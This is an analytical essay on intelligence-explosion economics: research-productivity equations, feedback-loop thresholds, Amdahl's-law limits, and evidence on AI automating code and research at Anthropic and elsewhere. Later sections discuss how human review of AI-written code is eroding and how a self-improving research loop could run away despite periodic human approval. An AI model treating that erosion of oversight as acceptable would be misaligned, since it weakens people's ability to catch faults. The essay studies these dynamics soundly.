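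If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls toward zero. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology's growth rate settles at n/(1 − φ). Jones set φ to 0.5 in a simulation of history since 25,000 BC. With that value, 1% more researchers every year gives technological growth of 2% a year. Adding even a million researchers would raise that rate only temporarily, unless the total number of researchers kept growing faster than before.

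This theory can explain both why growth accelerated in the distant past and why it has been steady in modern times. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although growth in total world output accelerated over the last ten thousand years. He attributes the difference to the demographic transition. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that models with diminishing returns to research predict the steady growth seen since 1880. In the same models, growth can accelerate if more output again produces more people.

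Roodman is less satisfied with the explanation for steady growth. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person kept averaging about 1.7% a year. One possible answer is that the number of researchers can grow faster than the population if a rising share of people work in research. This can't continue forever, because the share can't exceed 100%.

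### Harder ideas against more minds

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the rate of improvement in a field with the research effort behind it to measure how much additional research the economy has needed. For computer chips, they found the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity mentioned earlier. Chipmakers had to double their research effort about every ten years to keep improving chips at the same pace.

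Roodman cites one estimate of how much more research effort is needed as technology improves, covering the whole American economy between 1930 and 2015. When technology is 1% better, researchers need 3.1% more effort to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. When technology doubles, they need more than eight times the original effort. The estimate corresponds to an exponent φ of −2.1 in Jones's equation, far below the 0.5 in his simulation. A negative exponent means that existing discoveries make new ones harder on balance.

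In Kremer's loop, when land has a weight of one third in production, 1% better technology supports 3% more people and so 3% more research. By the modern estimate, steady growth would need 3.1% more research, so growth would slowly lose speed. However, Kremer called one third a generous figure and also considered a version with capital in which land has a weight of one tenth. There, 1% better technology supports 10% more people, which is easily enough for growth to accelerate. The modern estimate may not apply to ancient farmers at all. Still, the arithmetic helps explain why Garfinkel found that the model may stop predicting accelerating growth when one of its key values comes from more recent data.

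Proponents of an intelligence explosion can therefore draw on population history even if ideas get harder to find, because growth can still accelerate if output creates new researchers fast enough. Roodman gives an example in which output pays for more workers, machines, education and technology. Suppose each input starts at 1 and doubles in the first generation. If technology stayed the same, output would only double. Because technology doubles too, output quadruples, and the larger output then pays for a bigger rise in every input. In the next generation, output grows ninefold. In his formal version, harder ideas would remove this instability only if the exponent for technology's effect on research fell below −9, while the data of Bloom and colleagues give about −3 in the same equation. But in his model more output can produce more people, and the demographic transition broke that link.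 Proponents argue that AI would restore it, because a company can use its revenue to run more AI researchers.

Sceptics can point out that the human feedback loop was slow. Even on Kremer's figures, the population growth rate only doubled between the ten millennia before the year 1 and the sixteen centuries after it. Much of this slowness comes from the many years a child needs to become an inventor, a delay that proponents would expect software to shorten. The falling productivity of research is harder to dismiss. Chipmakers increased their research effort eighteenfold only to maintain the same pace of progress, so a large increase in the number of AI researchers might also keep progress steady rather than accelerate it.

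Population history also can't isolate the effect of more minds, because additional people contributed more than thinking. A larger farming population had more labor and more fields, and people tried new seeds and tools as they worked, so the number of experiments grew with the population. An extra AI researcher does not bring a proportional share of chips and data. If research needs those as much as it needs thinking, the historical effect of more people overstates what more minds alone could do.

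## What changes in the growth equation when AI does the research

The demographic transition broke the link between better technology and more researchers, and automating research could restore it. A more efficient AI system needs fewer chips, so the same chips can run more copies of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

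### The research equation

The standard starting point is Jones's equation from the previous section, with an exponent added to research labour and φ written as 1 − β. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. A constant that only sets the units is missing here.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is lower, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, illustrate the problem by noting that nine women can't make a baby in a month. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by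 only about 50%.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. Once efficiency has doubled, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth if β is 1, and a quarter if β is 2. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

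### Three sources of research labour

For human researchers, the equation gives the two results described in the previous section. If the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes four months, the next three take 8, 16 and 32 months.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too, because adding researchers raises its growth rate while new ideas getting harder to find lowers it. The two effects balance when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. For example, if λ/β is 0.7 and the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, efficiency growth settles at about 7% a year.

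The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Because r describes research by people as well as by AI, economists can estimate it from past data by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, labour is no longer an outside input. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as L = C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Putting this into the research equation gives

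dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves, even with no additional chips or people. If r is below 1, growth slows. According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985, and Hans Moravec did so later, in models of AI speeding up Moore's law.

A simple model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows why the threshold is 1. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, two researchers finish the 6 in 3 months and four finish the 18 in 4.5 months, so progress slows. If those doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 1.5 months and just over one month, so progress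 speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

In this model, r is the strength of the feedback loop. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, and doubling research effort produces r further doublings of efficiency.

The equation rests on the assumption that every doubling of cumulative research produces the same number of doublings in efficiency, however advanced the field is. Forethought points to a similar pattern in transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell for decades by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. But this pattern relates costs to production, not research, and research spending on both technologies was rising at the same time. Forethought accepts that most of its evidence for the equation is speculative or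 indirect.

### A worked example

The table sets β at 1 and supposes that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months in every case.

| Who does the research | Length of the first five doublings (months) | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | about 350,000 years |
| AI on fixed chips, r = 0.7 | 4, 4.9, 6.1, 7.5, 9.2 | 91 years |
| AI on fixed chips, r = 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6.7 years |
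| AI on fixed chips, r = 1.2 | 4, 3.5, 3.0, 2.6, 2.3 | 2.4 years |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. At r = 1.2, each takes about 13% less time than the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take a finite amount of time. With a first doubling of 4 months, the total is 4 / (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, after which efficiency is mathematically infinite.

With β at 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which is above the usual maximum of 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 11% less time than the last, and the sum of the doubling times rises to about 37 months. Forethought also sets λ at 1, and for r = 0.7 it finds that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the table. So r determines whether the doublings get shorter or longer, but calculating by how much requires both λ and β.

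A company could see a year of dramatic progress after automating its research even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain that pace. In Forethought's example, AI has just taken over all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes only a month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings raise efficiency about thirtyfold in less than a year, an increase that Forethought very roughly compares to the recent yearly gain from better software and more chips combined.

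Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Forethought suggests that people might keep progress near that point by restricting research when progress seems too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and eased lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

The example uses values of r on both sides of the threshold because the evidence does not settle which side the true value is on. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

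### Where the infinity comes from

The equation reaches infinity at 31 months because nothing in it stops the doublings from getting shorter. After 50 doublings, efficiency would be about a million billion times its starting level, and the next doubling would take three hours. Training runs and other delays would stop the doublings from shortening at this rate much earlier.

Ord writes that he isn't sure whether anyone working on these models believes capability will literally become infinite. He compares the models to those of exponential growth, which often fit the early part of a process well but fail once something like overcrowding sets in. A model of accelerating growth can likewise be accurate over a large range of capabilities and then stop applying as the process nears a limit.

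Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling on software efficiency in their model, arguing that no software could ever make a basic calculator think as well as a top human expert. In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling. With a ceiling 36 doublings away, which is within their range of estimates, progress would accelerate for about six doublings and then start to slow. Efficiency would have improved 64-fold by then, a large gain but tiny compared with what the equation predicts without a ceiling. They admit that their estimate of the distance to the ceiling involves a fair amount of guesswork, and that r might fall along a different path.

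Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A × log(A), in which the growth rate rises by the same amount with each doubling, whereas in the Jones equation it rises by the same percentage. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, which are 12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the pattern continues, these times have no finite sum, so efficiency never becomes infinite, although it eventually outgrows any exponential. In models that use a fixed power of A, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Accelerating progress would therefore not be evidence that growth is heading for infinity.

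### Adding up the feedback paths

The condition r > 1 applies to a loop in which efficiency creates AI labour and AI labour improves efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that allows for more feedback paths and for exponents that vary. They multiply the elasticities along each path from existing efficiency to new improvements in efficiency, then add the products. With outside inputs fixed, growth accelerates if the sum is above 1.

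Applied to the Jones equation with AI labour, the calculation has two paths:

- The direct path from existing efficiency to new improvements has an elasticity of 1 − β.
- On the path through AI labour, 1% more efficiency provides 1% more AI researchers, and 1% more researchers speed up progress by λ%. The product is 1 × λ = λ.

The sum is 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 exactly when λ > β, so the condition r > 1 is a special case of the general one.

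In the basic model by Cunningham and colleagues, the second path runs through AI's capability, since a more capable model is a better researcher as well as a cheaper one. The earlier example of such a path had a strength of 0.4. If the direct path has a strength of 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and growth slows. If the direct path's strength is 0.7, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates, even though neither path is strong enough to cause this alone.

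Additional paths can carry the loop over the threshold in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues separate how efficiently a company trains models from how efficiently it runs them. Running models more efficiently gives the company more AI labour, which it can use to look for better ways to train them. This extra path could be enough even if the path through training falls short on its own. But when several things grow at once and affect each other, researchers have to calculate the strength of the whole network rather than add up the paths. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also include paths through the wider economy, where AI helps pay for more chips. They find that growth becomes explosive if the paths together overcome diminishing returns.

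Elasticities are practical because researchers may be able to measure how strongly research responds to better AI without knowing exactly how intelligence, labour and experiments combine. But each measurement applies only to the time when it was made. If AI takes over most of the easy work and the rest depends on scarce people or chips, the elasticity falls, and so does the sum.

### Why full automation is not enough

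*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more recent version of Good's "unquestionably" claim, that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough—enough to kick off intense feedback loops".

This argument leaves out the part of the research equation that describes how hard ideas are to find. Automating research changes where the labour comes from but does not reduce that difficulty. At r = 0.7, each doubling will take longer than the last even if AI does every step of the research. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research and development would speed up the transformation of the economy as a whole but might not be enough to produce it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only about a 50% chance that the software loop alone is strong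 enough to sustain acceleration.

Good could reply that he meant machines that become more intelligent, while the equation includes only their number. Ord similarly writes that a model in which A is efficiency strictly describes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips run more and more AI researchers of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do so when that brought greater gains.

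Davidson and Houlden try to include intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of researchers. They count an improvement in capability as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. Tadepalli objects to treating the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. Under the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and that seems right. A large group of beginners can run many experiments and still miss an idea that one exceptional researcher would have seen.

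He therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Each has its own returns to research, and both returns have to be above 1 for lasting acceleration. If only efficiency improves quickly, the same chips can run more and more AI researchers, but progress is eventually limited by the tasks that people still have to do. Rapid improvement in capability alone lets AI take over more tasks, but a fixed number of chips then has to be spread across all of them. The lower return determines the long-run outcome, so with returns of 1.5 for efficiency and 0.8 for capability, growth eventually slows.

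In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but growth can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. Acceleration therefore does not require full automation. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not the computing power for experiments and training, so meeting its two conditions would not guarantee explosive growth in a real laboratory.

Ord's lower bound holds if AI can already do all the research, because extra intelligence can then only help. But while some tasks still need people, the number of AI researchers can grow quickly without a matching gain in research, so the bound does not hold. Good was wrong to treat an explosion as certain, but that does not settle how likely one is.

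### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The feedback loop requires AI to be good only at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities count towards the sum of the feedback paths, so the loop could accelerate while AI improves at an ordinary pace at nursing, law or management.

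Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if the gain from each doubling of algorithmic efficiency shrinks more slowly than the time each doubling takes. Suppose that r is 1.2, so that successive doublings take 4, 3.5 and 3 months. If these doublings raise broad capability by 10%, 8% and 6.4%, its growth falls from about 2.5% a month to 2.1%, even though algorithms are improving faster. This might happen if AI surpassed people at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work.

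Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in work where AI can easily check its own results, such as programming and mathematics. Even a narrow acceleration would have large effects. They acknowledge that the line between narrow and broad is a simplification, because an AI system that is good only at improving algorithms might find one that learns new skills from very few examples, and progress would then spread to other work.

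Even within AI research, acceleration may be temporary, because particular tasks may have little room for improvement or because AI may improve only one of several parts that a model needs. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling the efficiency of that process cuts the total to 75 units, which makes training 33% more efficient. Doubling it again adds 20%, and a third doubling adds 11%. The total never falls below the 50 units that the first process uses.

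A temporary spurt and a lasting acceleration both begin with a rising growth rate, so we can't tell from a few months of faster progress which is under way. Tadepalli avoids this problem in theory by counting only acceleration that continues however far the technology advances. No real acceleration would qualify, since every technology has limits. In practice, the size of the gain before the acceleration ends matters more than whether the acceleration could continue forever.

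Cunningham and colleagues suggest looking at which kinds of algorithm AI is improving most. They expect the largest gains where a result takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where checking an idea takes many more. If progress depends on both, rapid gains in running models would stall unless AI also sped up work on architectures.

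## Partial automation and the research steps people still do

The research equation covers laboratories where either people or AI systems do all the work. AI companies in 2026 are somewhere in between, and simple arithmetic shows how much the steps people still do can slow research.

### The ceiling set by the human share

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on writing code and running experiments and 20 on choosing the question and judging the results. If AI did the 80 days' work instantly, the project would take 20 days and be five times as fast. In general, if AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project takes 1 − f of its former time, and the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does its share s times as fast as people, rather than instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/s).

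| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

If AI does its share of the work instantly, only the remaining human work takes time, so the ceiling on research speed rises fastest as automation nears completion. Automating another 5% of the work makes little difference at the halfway point, but going from 90% to 95% halves the human work and doubles the ceiling. Automating the last 1% removes the ceiling altogether, which is the best argument for treating a closed loop as a special case.

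If AI is ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 times to 10. Automating the last human step therefore makes a large difference only if everything else takes almost no time. In AI research, much of the rest is experiments and training runs, which take time whether a person or an AI starts them.

A fixed human share also can't produce lasting acceleration. In the earlier example, a fixed number of people needed 4, 8 and 16 months for successive doublings of efficiency. A fivefold speed-up cuts these to 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 months, but each doubling still takes twice as long as the last. Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, because people could spend most of their time on the small fraction of work that sets the direction. If that fraction is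 5%, research could become up to twenty times as fast. But the gain would compound only if the fraction kept falling fast enough, as in Tadepalli's model.

### Weak links and substitutes

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the human steps. Economists use a more flexible version, in which production consists of many tasks and machines take them over one by one. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in 2017. They found that the tasks left to people may hold growth back, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

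How much the remaining tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. At any value below 1, every task is essential, and economists call the scarce ones weak links. With two equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5, total output is 1 if each task yields 2 units. Raising one task to 10 units lifts the total to 1.67, and raising it to 1,000 lifts the total to 1.996, but no increase in that task alone can lift the total above 2.

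Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for the most that automation can add to output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). They set σ at 0.3 for the American economy. At that value, infinitely productive machines doing half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20%.

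This is much more pessimistic than Amdahl's law because the formula holds all other inputs fixed, so people whose tasks are automated do not help with the remaining ones. If people did all the work before and can move freely to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ), which gives Amdahl's law when σ is 0.

| σ | 80% automated, people stay put | 80% automated, people move | 95% automated, people stay put | 95% automated, people move |
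|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The ceiling therefore depends heavily on whether programmers who no longer write code are good at choosing research questions, and on how far cheap AI work can replace human judgement. Both are hard to observe in a research laboratory. A laboratory that can test a hundred ideas has less need for someone who can pick the best ten, but it needs enough computing power for a hundred tests.

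Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if private American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even with existing machines improving as fast as they did. The gains from improving machines at the same tasks are soon limited by weak links, the less productive tasks that hold back total output. The calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks businesses automated in each period, which the two economists call a "heroic measurement". Under those estimates, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

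They then simulated a future in which machines take over tasks in both research and production. If machines keep improving as they have across the economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth speeds up in both cases, but it explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI company heads to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. The two groups are partly thinking of different systems. Jones and Tonetti's weak links include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building, neither of which an AI company needs to do to build its next model. Jones and Tonetti's simulation is therefore a better guide to how quickly AI could transform the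 economy than to whether AI research can speed itself up.

The weak links in research are the decisions that people still make. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that desktop computers give each person 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of such tasks.

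Proponents can accept all of this and still expect growth to rise dramatically. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that even if large parts of the economy stay in human hands, the temporary gains before growth slows would be massive. Likewise, a laboratory that becomes twenty times as fast would make massive gains even if its progress later slowed.

### Code and research decisions at Anthropic

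By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production, up from low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its tracing method misses some of Claude's lines and because other software generated part of the remainder. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

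Amdahl's law uses the share of working time that AI takes over, not the share of lines it writes. If engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code and Claude now writes 80% of the code, AI has taken over 32% of the work. The maximum speed-up is then about 1.5 times, rather than the 5 times you would get by treating 80% as the share of working time.

Claude also does some work that is less clearly defined. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave to Claude Code, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. In one case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. That work was difficult, but it had a clear end, when the jobs stopped crashing, which research questions seldom have.

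Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments from January to March 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while investigating an open-ended problem with Claude. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

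Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. How often Claude would improve on a researcher's choices overall depends on how common each kind of moment is. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence because both were given the same test, although a Claude model judged the results. The test also covers only single steps in investigations that a person had already decided were worthwhile.

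Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that OpenAI planned for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns", followed by a fully automated workforce. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage. By "intern" it meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide what to work on.

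### Agents with a research question of their own

Outside the companies, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested what happens when people hand a whole research project to AI agents (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

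An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own thinking, additional credit for renting chips, and full web access. The original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the table paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and recognised their own early ideas in them.

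The agents then gave up on their best ideas too quickly, after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The table agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

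More criticism did not help. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The AI reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed in with minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

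Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using OpenAI's agent software. The model made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the earlier run by finding a real set of drifting data, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and might have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. To address possible bias, they invited other experts to judge the work and released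 the reviews, though they could not release the logs for one paper until it was published. The result also differed from what most of the team had expected. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve.

The agents failed to judge which results to trust and when an approach was a dead end, which Anthropic describes as human strengths. But the experiment tested complete delegation, and a laboratory doesn't have to work that way. A supervisor who checked in on the first evening could have spent a few minutes of the six-day project telling the persona agent to find better data and keep exploring. Human judgement may therefore be indispensable in such work yet take very little time.

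It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic argues that new paradigms arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Hyperdimensional illustrates the point with an imaginary laboratory where 800 of the 1,000 technical staff look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 look for a new one. AI could multiply the efforts of the 800 even if it never had a great idea, and it could help the 200 by running many variations on a person's idea.

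If computing power were scarce, people would also have to divide the chips among competing projects. Hyperdimensional describes this as a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, and much harder to automate than coding. Automating it may be easier than that suggests. Managers argue over chips for months partly because they can't tell whose idea is better, so an AI that could reliably forecast the results would settle some of the arguments, though not disagreements about what the company should be trying to achieve.

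### What happened to code review

Of the steps people still do, reviewing has the best data, though the data come from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for approval) per engineer.

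The company reached the target after ten months. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with the change among developers whose use of AI stayed the same over those months. In their main estimate, AI raised output per developer by about half, and changes across the company accounted for the rest of the doubling. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because the developers who took it up might have become more productive anyway.

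Pull requests rose 3.1-fold compared with early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. If every change had needed as much human attention as before, the company could have handled only 1.5 times as many. Instead, it reduced the share of pull requests that any person reviewed from 89% to 68% and raised the share with an automated AI review from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

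The company saw some of the delay that Amdahl's law predicts. Changes it labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. But the human step was less fixed than the law assumes, because the company replaced part of it with AI and dropped another part.

It is hard to tell whether the code got worse. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss security holes, breakdowns and code that becomes difficult to maintain. Anthropic also has Claude check every proposed change and estimates that such checks would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents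 on its claude.ai service.

An AI company might be more careful about changing its models than a software company is about changing an ordinary product. But both have the same incentive to cut human review, and that incentive grows as AI writes more code.

### Keeping people in the loop on purpose

People may remain in the research loop even when AI could do their work. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires it.

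Safety is another reason. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, and Anthropic thinks such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Anthropic expects people to work mainly on oversight and checking results if AI does the research.

The effect of human review on growth depends on whether the reviewing increases with the amount of research. If somebody has to read every change, research can't grow faster than the amount of reading, and the loop has the ceiling that Amdahl's law describes. If a committee instead takes a week to approve each new model, the delay is the same however much research went into it. This would limit the loop to at most one round a week, which might give people time to notice a problem and stop. But if the loop strength is above 1, the gains would still grow from round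 to round, so the loop could run away even with people approving every round.

A weekly committee meeting adds little delay when the rest of the round takes six months. Once the rest takes only a week, waiting for approval doubles the length of the round, so the temptation to drop approval is greatest when AI is improving fastest. A company that was alone in keeping its checks would also lose ground to competitors, much as Anthropic expects of a company that pauses on its own. He et al. advise software companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of human review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without review. The company they studied had named the number of pull requests as its only measure of success, and that number did not show that people were reading less of the code.

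## Copying researchers and speeding them up

Yudkowsky argues that the human mind not only has a fixed design but also can't be sped up or copied. An AI that does research is a program, so a company with enough chips could speed it up and copy it. How much this would help research depends on how much of research is thinking and how well many researchers can work in parallel.

### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

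In an old argument about speed, hypothetical researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and they are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The third doubling takes six months, the eleventh 17 hours and the twentieth two minutes. The endless series of doublings adds up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes mathematically infinite.

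This reasoning is at least forty years old. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045, five to ten years after a general theory of how machines solve problems.

The argument assumes that only thinking takes time. It also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, but this second assumption matters less. Chipmakers have had to double their research effort about every ten years, so each two-year step needs roughly 15% more work than the last. With that increase, the series adds up to 4.7 years instead of 4.

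Waiting changes the result much more. Suppose the original two years consist of 18 months of thinking and six months of building factories and chips, which faster thought can't shorten. The steps then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and they never fall below six. Ten doublings take eight years instead of slightly less than four. Growth eventually becomes exponential, with speed doubling every six months, four times the original rate, but speed never becomes infinite.

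In AI research, much of the waiting is for experiments. A project might need 10 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for runs to finish. If the researchers think 100 times as fast, the project takes 20.1 days instead of 30, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 1.5 times, however fast they think.

Researchers that fast would probably change how they work, though. To them, 20 days of waiting would feel like five and a half years. They could use the time to study earlier results or design smaller experiments. If they put ten times as much thought into the project and this halved the waiting, the project would take 11 days, a 2.7-fold gain. The value of speed therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

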